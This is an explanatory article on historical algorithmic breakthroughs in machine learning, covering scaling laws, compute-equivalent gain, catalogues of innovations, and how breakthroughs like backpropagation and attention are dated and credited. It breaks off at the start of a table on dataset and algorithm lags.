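# Historical algorithmic breakthroughs in machine learning and their use in forecasting

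## What is an algorithmic breakthrough in machine learning?

An algorithmic breakthrough in machine learning is a change in how people build or train models that has an unusually large effect on what the models can do or what they cost to train. Innovation is the broader term for any identifiable change in how people build or train models, from a new network design to a small adjustment of the training procedure. There is no agreed threshold for calling an innovation a breakthrough, so each study that counts breakthroughs sets its own, and its count depends on that choice.

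Researchers have catalogued and dated past innovations and measured their effects, partly to write the history of the field and partly to predict where it is going. The usual example is the move from the LSTM network design to the Transformer in the years after 2017. Hardly anyone disputes that this was a breakthrough, but how large it was depends on what one measures and at what scale.

### Models, loss and training compute

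A model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next in a text. To train it, a program runs the model on a batch of text, compares its probabilities with the tokens that actually follow, and adjusts each parameter slightly to make those tokens more probable. The program repeats this step perhaps hundreds of thousands of times. This first, general stage is called pretraining. Developers then shape the model's behaviour and reasoning in later stages, together called post-training.

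Loss measures a model's error. For language models it is normally the cross-entropy, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, averaged over a test text. If the model gives the right token a probability of 1 in 20, the loss on that token is ln 20, or about 3.0. A lower loss is better, but a model cannot reach zero because most sentences have more than one reasonable continuation.

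Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in a training run, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) uses the now-standard estimate C ≈ 6ND, where C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For each parameter and token, running the model forward takes about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, and calculating the corrections to the parameters takes about four more. Training a model with a billion parameters on 20 billion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

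A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates loss to model size, data or compute. Kaplan and colleagues found that the loss of well-proportioned Transformers falls as compute to the power −0.05, so ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11 per cent. That is a modest return. What made the result so influential, according to *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), is that the pattern holds over many orders of magnitude, which allows developers to predict the performance of an expensive model from cheap ones. Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and fitted a fuller version:

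L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss, which comes from the unpredictability of text itself. The second term is the added loss from the model's finite size, and the third is the added loss from training it on finite data. A, B, α and β are constants that the researchers estimate from their runs. No theory guarantees that the curve continues beyond the range of the experiments.

### The LSTM and the Transformer

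A long short-term memory (LSTM) network is a recurrent network, which processes text one token at a time and carries a running summary, the hidden state, from each position to the next. A computer cannot calculate the state at position 100 until it has calculated the state at position 99, which underuses hardware built to do thousands of operations at once. This step-by-step processing also makes long-range connections hard to learn, because information from the start of a long passage has to be preserved through every step in between.

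Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues removed the recurrence in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). In their Transformer, every position has a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. The network multiplies the query at one position with the keys at the others, converts the results into weights that sum to one, and outputs the weighted sum of the values. This operation, called attention, connects any two positions in a single step, and during training the computer can process all positions of a text in parallel. However, the work of comparing positions grows with the square of the text's length.

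"Attention Is All You Need" compared two sizes of Transformer with GNMT, a recurrent translation system from Google. On English-to-German translation, GNMT scored 24.6 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, after about 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP of training. The smaller Transformer scored 27.3 after 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, about a seventh of the compute. On English-to-French, where there was far more training data, the smaller Transformer scored below GNMT, but the larger one scored above it with about a sixth of GNMT's compute.

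### Compute-equivalent gain

An improvement of 2.7 BLEU points means little to anyone outside translation research, and it can't be added to a percentage of correctly labelled images. Even on a single scale, gains of the same size can differ in significance. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, point out that going from 94.99 to 99.99 per cent accuracy is far more impressive than going from 89 to 94. They instead held performance fixed and measured how much less compute a newer method needs to reach it.

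*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) defines a measure for a single innovation, the compute-equivalent gain. Two models are trained with the same compute C, one with the innovation and one without it. The gain is C′/C, where C′ is the estimated compute that the method without the innovation would need to match the performance of the model with it.

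A single number can describe an innovation's gain only if the gain is the same for small and large training runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, instead treat the gain as a function of compute, f(C). If the older method, or reference algorithm, needs compute C to reach some level of performance, the new method needs C/f(C) to reach the same level.

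Suppose an old method needs 10²⁰ FLOP to reach a loss of 3.0 and a new one needs 10¹⁹. Then f(10²⁰) = 10. What happens at other scales depends on the two scaling laws. If the reducible loss (the part above E) falls with the same exponent for both methods, their curves are parallel on a logarithmic plot and the gain is 10 everywhere. Such an innovation is scale-invariant. Now suppose instead that the exponents are −0.06 for the old method and −0.08 for the new one. Setting the two losses equal shows that the new method's compute grows only as C^0.75, and so f(C) grows as C^0.25:

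| Old method's compute, C | New method's compute for the same loss | Gain, f(C) |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ FLOP | 10¹⁶ FLOP | 1 |
| 10²⁰ FLOP | 10¹⁹ FLOP | 10 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | 100 |

This is a scale-dependent innovation. A researcher who tried the new method only at 10¹⁶ FLOP would have seen no benefit, and one who tried it only below that scale would have seen worse results. Sanderson and colleagues, in *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), call this type of advance "compute-dependent", meaning that it does little or even harms performance at a baseline level of compute but helps with more. The invented exponents are not far from those that Gundlach and colleagues fitted on small models, 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for a modern Transformer.

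Effective compute is the amount of compute the old method would have needed for the same result, which equals training compute multiplied by the gain. With a constant gain of 10, a run of 10²² FLOP has an effective compute of 10²³ FLOP. With the gains in the table, the same run has a gain of 100 and an effective compute of 10²⁴ FLOP.

Between the second and third rows of the table, training compute rises a thousandfold, but effective compute rises ten-thousandfold. A historian could mistake the extra factor of ten for algorithmic progress, which is the fall over time in the training compute needed for a fixed performance, even though nobody invented anything between the two runs. Better training data creates a similar ambiguity. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) state in *Algorithmic progress in language models* that their estimates combine improvements in algorithms and data and cannot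 separate the two.

The gain also depends on which measure of performance one holds fixed. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the training behind InstructGPT, an early model tuned to follow instructions, improved instruction-following by more than a 3,900-fold increase in compute would have, but did not improve results on many other language tests. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM also varies with the test, though less. Kaplan and colleagues found that LSTMs predict tokens near the start of a passage as well as Transformers do and fall behind only on later ones, so the measured advantage is smaller on short passages.

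### Three things that people call a breakthrough

Some breakthroughs are new ideas. Before 2017, attention was nearly always added to a recurrent network. The Transformer's new idea was to remove the recurrence. It makes sense to judge an idea by whether anyone had it before and how much later work builds on it. Compute-equivalent gain is a poor measure of a new idea's importance, because the idea may appear years before the hardware or supporting techniques needed to use it well.

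Other breakthroughs achieve a known result with less compute. A clear example is the 2022 Chinchilla work, which revised how to divide compute between model size and training text. Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers with ten times more compute to make the model 5.5 times larger and the training text only 1.8 times longer. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that both should grow equally, by a factor of about 3.2. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. They used the same compute budget as the earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests. A history of concepts might leave this out because the new idea is only a corrected ratio, but it matters because it saves compute, which is what compute-equivalent gain measures. Ho and colleagues estimate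 the gain at two- to fourfold for the largest models of the time.

Other methods make a new result or a larger scale possible. Tensor and pipeline parallelism split one model across many chips, so developers can train models too large for any single chip. These methods barely change the number of operations needed to train a given model, so their compute-equivalent gain is about 1, and an efficiency study would show almost no improvement. The proper measure is the largest training run anyone can carry out, or the date when a task first becomes feasible. If the old method's performance levels off below what the new one achieves, no amount of compute closes the gap, and f(C) is undefined there. Hernandez and Brown, who measured efficiency themselves, thought that new capabilities were probably a larger part of progress than the efficiency gains they observed.

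The Transformer qualifies on all three counts, which helps explain why estimates of its importance differ so much. It was a new idea, it translated German with less compute, and its parallel design made much larger training runs practical. Ho and colleagues concede that their estimate of its compute-equivalent gain may be too low, because some of the benefit they credit to growing compute may have depended on the Transformer's parallel design.

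### From the record to a forecast

Forecasters want to know whether this history is regular enough to extrapolate, either by counting breakthroughs or by extending a trend. Neither method requires knowing what the next invention will be. If the field has produced four breakthroughs of a given size in twenty years, one might expect roughly one every five years from now on. If innovations of all sizes together halve the compute needed for a given result every year, ten more years at that rate would reduce it about a thousandfold.

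The count works only if the catalogue applies the same threshold to the whole period. This is difficult because the importance of a recent method is often harder to judge than that of an old one. The rate must also be stable, or change for reasons the forecaster can model. Past breakthroughs came while the field's funding and staff were growing fast. Hernandez and Brown report that private investment in AI start-ups rose from $7 billion in 2012 to $40 billion in 2018, and think it likely that this growth was needed to keep progress at the pace they measured. If the rate stayed constant only because effort rose rapidly, it is weak evidence that the rate would be the same at constant effort.

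Extending a trend also requires that the measured gains came from a continuing supply of innovations. A post in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in the field, raises the possibility that much of the apparent progress came instead from better data and from a few changes whose benefits grew as training runs did. In that case, the trend might continue only as long as training runs keep growing. The gains must also be improvements over the methods in use today. Each year's new model can have a larger advantage over an LSTM while its advantage over the previous year's Transformer stays the same, and only the advantage over the Transformer helps someone who already trains Transformers.

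## How have researchers compiled lists of past breakthroughs?

Some researchers compile lists of past breakthroughs by relying on expert judgement about which ideas mattered. Others trace the innovations in working models, or use external measures such as citations and record scores. The resulting lists overlap little. Backpropagation, which calculates how to correct each parameter of a neural network, has five entries in a general timeline of machine learning. A catalogue of the innovations behind two modern language models omits it, although developers could not have trained either model without it.

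### Expert judgement

In 2018 the Median Group, a research group interested in when advanced AI might arrive, listed the major technical insights in the history of AI and recorded who discovered each one. The group wanted the list for a forecasting model, and this shaped what it counted. It defined an insight as a fundamental advance in understanding that lets machines do more without using more resources. This definition separates new ideas from growth in computing power. It also seems to rule out tensor and pipeline parallelism, which mainly let developers use more chips at once.

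*More Insight Timelines*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a timeline of all the insights that current AI required, and says it stretches back to China's Han dynasty, which ended in AD 220. Including every required insight makes it hard to avoid going back that far, because neural networks need calculus, linear algebra and probability, each of which needed earlier mathematics. The compilers therefore have to decide for themselves where to stop.

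Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of machine learning* gives no threshold for inclusion. It begins with Pascal's mechanical calculator of 1642 and includes the Jacquard loom, the first issue of a journal and John Snow's 1854 map of cholera cases, which it treats as an early success for the nearest-neighbour method. The timeline is fine as a history, but a count of its entries would mean very little.

Unlike a mechanical rule, experts can credit an idea that is so old that nobody cites it, or one that mattered greatly for ten years and then went out of use. But a second group of experts would produce a different list, and there would be no way to settle which was right. People also kept looking for alternatives, and in 2020 someone posted an open request for lists of this kind on the discussion forum LessWrong.

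*More Insight Timelines* asks for similar lists in other fields, with judgements about the relative importance of each entry. These judgements matter for forecasting because, in an unweighted list, the Transformer and a slightly better activation function (the simple non-linear step inside a network's layers) count as one insight each.

### Tracing what working models use

Researchers can avoid some of these arguments by starting from models that work and identifying the techniques they use. Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen (2023) did this in *Who is leading in AI?*, as part of a comparison of industrial laboratories. They took candidate techniques from a published survey of large language models, then searched the works cited by the survey and by the models' own papers for the earliest paper to introduce each technique. They then checked which of the ten largest publicly documented language models,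 as of June 2023, had adopted it.

The resulting list has 26 innovations. Some belong to pretraining, such as the Transformer and the Chinchilla scaling laws, and others belong to post-training, such as instruction tuning. A couple are ways of using a finished model, such as chain-of-thought prompting, in which the user gets the model to write out its reasoning.

Cottier and colleagues left out several techniques for reasons unrelated to how much they helped. They wanted to compare companies, so they excluded work that came only from universities, including Adam, a widely used method for adjusting a model's parameters during training. They dropped weight decay, which discourages large parameter values, because they could not determine its origin, which may trace back to a 1943 Soviet mathematics paper. They also dropped the practice of restarting a run from a saved copy when the loss suddenly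 jumps, because they suspected that many developers did this without reporting it.

The researchers call their choices "somewhat arbitrary", and they found that removing a single disputed entry, prompting for in-context learning (putting examples of a task into the text that the model reads), would make OpenAI and Meta swap places in the ranking. They also tried weighting innovations by how many of the ten models had adopted them, but this barely changed the companies' relative positions. Google's 14 innovations had 55 adoptions, OpenAI's five had 19 and Meta's three had 13. Adoption is only a rough guide to importance, because all ten models might use a technique that cuts training costs by just one per cent.

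Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, started from two models, Llama 3 from Meta and DeepSeek-V3 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Both were among the best open models (models whose parameters anyone can download) when they came out, and their developers described the training in detail. Each builds on earlier versions, so he also covered Llama 1, Llama 2 and DeepSeek-V2. He listed the pretraining innovations that the developers had implemented, regardless of how often other researchers had cited them. He also included work that had only inspired a modification, if the developers cited it.

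Barnett's catalogue contains 36 advances. Nine are methods for spreading training over many chips, eight change the network's architecture, and seven make each training step more efficient. Six change the training procedure, four concern data or the splitting of text into tokens, and two are scaling-law studies. According to Barnett's appendix, 13 of the 36 are more efficient ways of doing mathematically equivalent operations. Because the operations are equivalent, tensor parallelism and most of the others in this group have a compute-equivalent gain of about 1, so around a third of the catalogue would hardly show up in an efficiency study.

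### What the innovations in Barnett's catalogue cost to develop

Barnett built the catalogue to find out whether limits on computing would slow algorithmic progress. For each innovation, he estimated the total number of operations in the experiments, in FLOP, and the capacity of the hardware, in trillions of operations per second (TFLOP/s). To get the total, he estimated the compute for every model trained in the paper that introduced the innovation and added up the results. In some cases he got figures from the papers' authors.

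For the Transformer, for example, Vaswani and colleagues trained their main translation models and also ran ablations, which are experiments that remove or change one component at a time to see what it contributes. Barnett puts the total compute at 4.0 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, about twelve times what the smaller Transformer alone needed. The team used one machine with eight Nvidia P100 chips, and he puts their combined speed at 84.8 TFLOP/s. At full speed, the machine could have done all the experiments in five or six days.

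Nine of the 36 innovations needed a negligible number of operations, and most of these nine are methods for using hardware better. If a new method gives mathematically the same result as the old one, researchers can measure its speed over a few training steps instead of training a whole model. Those few steps may still need a very large machine. For PTD-P, a 2021 method that combines several ways of splitting a model across chips, Barnett lists negligible FLOP but hardware of 479,232 TFLOP/s, more than 5,000 times what the Transformer team had.

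Among the other 27, the compute used in experiments rose by a factor of 2.53 a year (95 per cent confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38), and hardware capacity rose by a factor of 2.14 (1.44 to 2.76). The pretraining compute that a dollar buys grows more slowly, by a factor of about 1.3 a year. Dividing 2.53 by 1.3 suggests that the cost of the experiments behind a typical innovation nearly doubled each year.

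Part of this rise may come from how Barnett chose his entries. He points out that developers know their own methods best and tend to cite them, and five of the 17 innovations he traced from DeepSeek-V3 are DeepSeek's own. These are recent, and some of the experiments were very large, with DeepSeek accounting for three of the seven entries above 10²³ FLOP. The older entries are mostly work from outside DeepSeek that began in small experiments. A catalogue that traced innovations from older models and included their developers' own work might show a slower rise.

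Barnett then asked how many of the 36 innovations would have been possible under a cap on compute, either on the operations (FLOP) a researcher may use or on the hardware a researcher may own. A cap at the training compute of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, would have ruled out only about half of them, as would a cap of eight H100s, Nvidia's data-centre chips. He concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that US export controls on chips are unlikely to slow it in rival countries. He adds that this could change if the trends continue. By 2028, the median innovation would need about 1,000 H100s, and the median among those with non-negligible compute would need 10²⁴ FLOP. Caps at those levels might have some effect, although they would still be 10 to 100 times below what developers used to train frontier models in 2025.

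Barnett notes that he may overstate the effect of caps, because researchers under a cap would run smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones earlier. But he counts only the experiments that appear in the papers. If a team tried thirty ideas for each one that worked, the search used far more compute than the published result. He also leaves out most of the later work that tested whether an innovation still helped at larger scale. I therefore trust the result more as an estimate of the compute needed to demonstrate a good idea than of the compute needed to find one.

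The appendix also has no hardware figure for 13 of the 36 entries, 12 of which date from 2022 or later. The estimate for the hardware cap is therefore weighted toward older and probably smaller projects. Half of the innovations also may not account for half of the progress. The Transformer was well under the GPT-2 cap, but the Chinchilla experiments, at about 10²³ FLOP, exceeded it. Barnett suggests that future work should compare the compute used to develop each innovation with its compute-equivalent gain, which would show how much progress a cap prevents.

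### Selecting by citations and record results

Epoch AI keeps a database of AI models, with 3,545 entries as of June 2026, and marks some of them as notable. A model qualifies if it meets any one of these conditions:

- its paper has over 5,000 citations;
- its training cost more than $1 million in 2023 dollars, or at least 1 per cent of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater;
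- it has more than a million monthly users;
- it was the best in the world at some task of genuine interest, normally on a recognised benchmark;
- it has an equivalent level of historical significance;
- Epoch's staff judge it to be at least as notable as the models that meet the other conditions.

Every entry must be a model that somebody trained. The database therefore includes the Stochastic Neural Analog Reinforcement Calculator, a learning machine that Marvin Minsky and Dean Edmonds built in 1951, but excludes a historically significant theoretical work on the same kind of system. This is reasonable for a database of models but awkward for counting innovations, because a model can qualify on cost alone without containing a new idea, and a good idea may first appear in a model that breaks no records.

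Selecting papers by citation count depends on the choice of threshold and database. Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide* earlier set the threshold at 1,000 citations, and Epoch AI's general description of its models data still gave that figure in July 2026. Cottier and colleagues, who ranked companies partly by citations, found that Semantic Scholar gave on average 1.9 times as many citations as OpenAlex, and 4.2 times as many for OpenAI's papers. A paper with 3,000 citations in OpenAlex could therefore pass the 5,000 threshold in Semantic Scholar.

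Record results can miss important work. Epoch AI notes that many neural-network breakthroughs performed worse than rival techniques when they appeared, and only later proved influential. It includes such cases under a separate criterion, historical significance, which it assesses using textbooks, reviews and citations in work on later notable models. The method therefore relies on expert judgement for breakthroughs that citation counts and record results miss.

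| Catalogue | Rule of inclusion | Size and period | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median Group | Insights that its compilers think current AI required | From Han-dynasty China to 2018, in its first version | Later work; methods that only allow larger training runs |
| Timelines Wiki | "Major" events, with no stated threshold | From 1642 | Any consistent line between innovations and other events |
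| Cottier and colleagues | Innovations from a survey, with a company behind them and a use in at least one of ten large language models | 26 innovations, 2016 to 2022 | Purely academic work; abandoned methods; closed models |
| Barnett | Pretraining innovations in Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and their predecessors | 36 innovations, 2014 to 2024 | Post-training; abandoned methods; closed models |
| Epoch AI | Trained models that pass a test of citations, cost, use, performance or significance | 3,545 models to June 2026, only some of them notable | Theory and bare algorithms; many models from before 2010 |

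### Six innovations under four rules

Six well-known innovations show how much the choice of rule matters: backpropagation, the LSTM, the Transformer, the Chinchilla rebalancing, dropout and FlashAttention. Dropout randomly switches off units of a network during training so that the network cannot depend too heavily on any one of them. FlashAttention, from 2022, reorganises the attention calculation so that the chip moves less data in and out of its slower memory, which gives the same result faster.

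In the next table, the columns for Barnett and for Cottier and colleagues show which innovations are on their lists. The other two columns show the result of applying the stated rule to each innovation.

| Innovation | Median Group's rule, in 2018 | Cottier and colleagues | Barnett | Epoch AI's rule for notable models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | Yes | No | No | Only as a network trained with it |
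| LSTM | Yes | No | No | As a trained network |
| Dropout | Arguable | No | No | Only as a network trained with it |
| Transformer | Arguable, as it was a year old | Yes, as three entries | Yes | As a trained network |
| Chinchilla rebalancing | Too late | Yes | Yes | As the model Chinchilla |
| FlashAttention | Too late | No | Yes | Doubtful, as the method itself learns nothing |

The LSTM is missing from both traced lists because the Transformer replaced it. This is survivorship bias, because a search that starts from today's models finds only methods still in use. Someone who had traced the methods behind Google's GNMT in 2016 would have put the LSTM near the top. Backpropagation is missing because it is so universal that developers no longer think of it as a choice they need to explain or cite.

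Only two of Barnett's 36 entries are older than the Transformer: byte-pair encoding, a way of splitting words into tokens, and warp specialization, a technique for programming graphics chips. The list leaves out most of the useful work done before 2017, so it is not a history of the field. It also leaves out ideas that failed, so it can't be used to estimate how many attempts it takes to get one success.

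Some catalogues favour recent work, while others favour older work. In Barnett's, 21 of the 36 entries date from 2022 to 2024. This could reflect faster innovation, but one would also expect it at a steady pace, since newer methods have had less time to go out of use and developers are more likely to describe them. Citation counts favour older work, because a paper needs years to collect 5,000 citations. Cottier and colleagues tried to correct for this in their ranking of companies by counting only citations from the year of publication and the next three years, but papers from 2020 onwards had less than the full period.

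Epoch AI's database contains few early models, even though older papers have had more time to collect citations. It has 215 models from before 2010 and 3,306 from 2010 or later. The compilers searched for recent language and vision models much more thoroughly, while for the early decades they relied mainly on textbooks and reviews. The difference therefore reflects both how many models people built and how thoroughly the compilers searched, and the totals alone don't show how much each contributed.

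FlashAttention is on Barnett's list but not on the one by Cottier and colleagues. It came from a university, so their restriction to companies would have excluded it anyway. The same restriction would remove seven entries from Barnett's list, including FlashAttention and AdamW, a modified version of Adam.

Company secrecy is a harder problem, because nobody outside can say how much is missing. Cottier and colleagues had to leave out GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 for lack of public information about their methods. Barnett relies on open models, so he misses anything that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind developed and kept secret. The gap is probably growing. The *Research and Development* chapter of Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index reports that companies produced over 90 per cent of notable models in 2025. The leading laboratories no longer disclose training code, parameter counts, dataset sizes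 or training time for several of the most resource-intensive systems. If a closed laboratory finds something first and an open one publishes it two years later, a catalogue will probably credit the second discovery and give the later date.

### Splitting and merging entries

Two compilers can agree on what happened and still count different numbers of innovations. Barnett has one entry for "Attention Is All You Need", while Cottier and colleagues have three: the general architecture, its encoder-decoder form, and its method of marking each token's position in the text. Cottier and colleagues also count the scaling laws of Kaplan and colleagues and the Chinchilla scaling laws that corrected them as separate innovations.

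Timelines Wiki has five entries for backpropagation, dated from 1970 to 1986. They cover Seppo Linnainmaa's general method of automatic differentiation (1970), Paul Werbos's dissertation (1974) and later paper (1981), the practical training of multilayer networks (1985–86), and the description by Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986). A researcher could reasonably count each as a separate step, or count the whole sequence as a single breakthrough and choose one date for it.

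Barnett's catalogue also has duplicates. Multi-token prediction, which trains a model to predict several upcoming tokens at once, appears twice, for the original work and for DeepSeek's version. Fill-in-the-middle training, in which a model learns to supply a missing passage, also appears twice. Merging these pairs reduces the total to 34.

A stricter editor could go further and count each group of related entries as one innovation. The list has four entries on pipeline parallelism and its variants, three on 8-bit arithmetic, three on closely related ways of dividing a model's memory among chips, two on rotary position embeddings (a later method of marking token positions), and two scaling-law studies. Merging the entries within each group would leave 25 innovations. A forecaster who divides the total by the number of years would then get a rate almost a third lower from the same history.

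Weighting the entries would make a list less sensitive to how finely its compiler splits breakthroughs. For example, the three Transformer entries could together carry the same weight as one undivided entry. But the weights are hard to choose. Adoption counts do not measure the size of an effect, and expert ratings bring back the disagreements that tracing was supposed to avoid. Measured gains are the obvious alternative, but few entries in these catalogues have been tested under comparable conditions.

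## How is a breakthrough dated?

A breakthrough can have at least four dates:

- the idea date, when someone first describes the method;
- the demonstration date, when someone first shows it working on the kind of problem that made it important;
- the adoption date, when most researchers in the area start using it;
- the frontier date, when it first makes a clear difference to the best models of the time.

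Idea dates show how quickly researchers produce new methods, and they matter most for deciding who deserves credit. Demonstration dates show when others could build on a method with some confidence. Adoption dates show how quickly a field adopts new methods. Someone who wants to predict when models will improve needs frontier dates, because a method described in an unread thesis doesn't improve any models. The gap between the idea and frontier dates is also useful, because if it usually lasts decades, the ideas behind the advances of the 2030s may already be published.

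### Backpropagation

Training a network requires calculating how the error would change if each parameter changed slightly. Backpropagation does this for every parameter in a single pass, using the chain rule of calculus to work backward from the error and reusing each intermediate result. Changing one parameter at a time and running the network again would take a million runs for a network with a million parameters.

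*Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning* (Schmidhuber, 2022) names a 1960 precursor to backpropagation in control theory and credits the general method to Seppo Linnainmaa's 1970 master's thesis in Helsinki. Linnainmaa was studying how rounding errors build up in a calculation, and his thesis had nothing to do with neural networks. *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?* (Griewank, 2012) says that several people in various fields had suggested the method since the late 1960s, if not earlier.

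According to Liu's *Backstory of backpropagation*, Paul Werbos worked out his version in 1971 but could not get it published until about 1982. David Rumelhart reinvented the method in 1982 without knowing of Linnainmaa's or Werbos's work. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) showed that a network trained this way creates useful new features in its hidden layers, the layers between input and output. The paper cites neither Linnainmaa nor Werbos. Liu concludes that Linnainmaa "has priority but no paternity", because later neural-network research did not derive from his thesis.

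The adoption date is harder to settle because different dates are defensible for shallow and deep networks. By mid-1987 backpropagation was already the most popular way to train multilayer networks, which were then shallow. Schmidhuber says it took four decades to win wide acceptance for deep networks, those with many layers. Before 2010, many researchers thought that deep networks first needed a separate stage of training on unlabelled data. His team then trained deep networks with plain backpropagation on graphics chips and set a record on MNIST, a standard test of reading handwritten digits.

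### Convolutional networks

A convolutional network applies the same small filter at every position in an image, so once it learns to detect a pattern in one place, it can detect it anywhere. Kunihiko Fukushima built the first deep one in 1979, alternating layers of filters with layers that shrink the image. In 1987 Alex Waibel combined convolution with backpropagation to recognise speech, and from 1989 Yann LeCun's team developed the approach for images. Law (2025) notes in *Convolutional neural networks* that AT&T used one of these networks, LeNet-5, to read bank cheques in the 1990s. The method was in commercial use more than a decade before most vision researchers adopted it.

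Researchers who doubted neural networks changed their minds after a series of competitions. Schmidhuber reports that his team's DanNet, a convolutional network trained on graphics chips, won four image contests in a row between May 2011 and September 2012. AlexNet, a similar network from Hinton's group in Toronto, then won the 2012 ImageNet contest, in which programs sort photographs into a thousand categories. Most accounts date the breakthrough to AlexNet. Some theorists had argued that training would get stuck at poor solutions, and LeCun told Communications of the ACM that experimental results, not theorems, convinced people otherwise. In this case the frontier date came before wide adoption, because the wins persuaded the field.

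### Attention

In March 1991 Schmidhuber described a pair of networks in which one learns to program the weights of the other. At each step t, the first network produces two vectors, which researchers now call a key k and a value v, and adds their product to a matrix of weights W:

W_t = W_{t−1} + v_t k_tᵀ

Multiplying this matrix by a query vector q gives

W_t q = Σ v_i (k_i · q), summed over all steps i up to t

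Each stored value therefore contributes to the output in proportion to how well its key matches the query. This is the Transformer's attention without the step that turns the matches into weights summing to one. In *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021) proved that the 1990s scheme is formally equivalent to a simplified, "linearised" attention. The matrix's fixed size limits how much it can hold, whereas a standard Transformer keeps every earlier key and value.

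In 2014 Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio added attention to a recurrent translation network, so that it could look back at particular words in the original sentence. Google's GNMT used attention in 2016, and the Transformer removed the recurrence in 2017. In *Five Months in Munich*, a 2026 newsletter reply to an essay by Schmidhuber, akmaier accepts that the mathematics goes back to 1991 but argues that the 2017 paper still introduced a new combination of attention with several parallel heads, position information, normalisation and a training recipe that suited the hardware and worked on real text.

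The idea date for attention could be 1991 or 2014. The equivalence is exact, but researchers didn't spell it out until 2021, four years after the Transformer, so 1991 is a poor guide to when the idea became available to people designing language models.

### Mixture of experts

Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan, Steven Nowlan and Hinton introduced the mixture of experts in 1991. It consists of several small networks, called experts, and a gating network that sets how much weight each expert's output gets for a given input. They showed that it worked on a small vowel-recognition problem. Every expert in this version processes every input, so it saves no compute.

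The version in current language models gives nearly all the experts a weight of zero and runs only the few that remain, so a model can have far more parameters without needing more operations per token. In 2017 Noam Shazeer and his colleagues at Google used this sparse version in LSTM language models with up to 137 billion parameters. Google announced in February 2024 that Gemini 1.5 Pro used a mixture of experts, and that December DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token. By the end of 2025 Meta, Alibaba and OpenAI had also released open models of this kind.

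If the sparse gate is the essential idea, the history starts much later than 1991. It is also uncertain when a leading model first used the method. Gemini 1.5 Pro may not have been the first, because OpenAI has never published the design of GPT-4, which came out in March 2023.

### Priority disputes

Schmidhuber has argued for years that the field credits the wrong people. When Hinton received the 2019 Honda Prize, Schmidhuber published a 6,300-word critique listing six misattributions, including backpropagation. Synced's *Who Invented Backpropagation?* (2020) reports that Hinton replied that he had never claimed to have invented it. He said he had clearly demonstrated that it could learn interesting internal representations, and that this had made it popular. Schmidhuber had written in 2015 that a method's inventors and popularisers should each get credit for what they did. The two men therefore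 disagree less about when backpropagation was invented than about what prize committees should say about it.

The argument returned in October 2024, when Hinton and John Hopfield won the Nobel Prize in Physics. In *The controversy surrounding AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton’s Nobel Prize misses the point*, Wadhwa (2024) saw a deeper problem with how society rewards innovation. Durham University's *Japanese scientists were pioneers of AI* (2024) made the case for Shun'ichi Amari, who in 1967 proposed a method similar to backpropagation and in 1972 a learning algorithm mathematically equivalent to Hopfield's 1982 network. It also noted that the North American and Japanese groups reached their results independently.

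LeCun, whom Schmidhuber accused in 2022 of rehashing old ideas, told Analytics India Magazine that having the germ of an idea does not earn someone all the credit for what follows. He described "a whole chain of contributions", from the idea to experiments, use on real problems, and products. He said the difficult part often begins when someone tries to make an idea work.

This reply is convincing for backpropagation. Linnainmaa's thesis left open whether a network's hidden layers would develop useful features, and Rumelhart and his co-authors answered that question by experiment. The reply is weaker where the inventor lacked only the hardware. Schmidhuber estimates that compute became about 1,000 times cheaper between 1970 and 1985, and that in the early 1990s it was still about a million times more expensive than in 2022. A large demonstration of attention was therefore impossible in 1991,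 however good the idea was. Schmidhuber admits an apparent conflict of interest, since his history features his own team's work prominently, and LeCun is not a neutral judge either.

Dettmers (2017), in *Credit assignment deep learning*, divides the credit differently, giving equal shares to ideas, communication and implementation. If one person has the idea, a thousand communicate it and a thousand implement it, the inventor gets a third of the credit and everyone else gets one part in 3,000. Under this split, a catalogue of ideas would leave out two-thirds of the contribution.

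The repeated rediscoveries of backpropagation are more useful to forecasters than knowing who deserves credit, because they suggest that it would have arrived at about the same time without any one of its inventors. If so, the delay before it became influential was probably due to something other than a shortage of ideas.

### Lags from algorithm and from dataset

In 2016 the researcher Alexander Wissner-Gross proposed that a lack of data had usually delayed AI breakthroughs. In Edge's *Datasets Over Algorithms*, he compared the age of the main algorithm with that of the main dataset for six well-known AI milestones.

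| Milestone | Algorithm | Age of algorithm | Dataset | Age of dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
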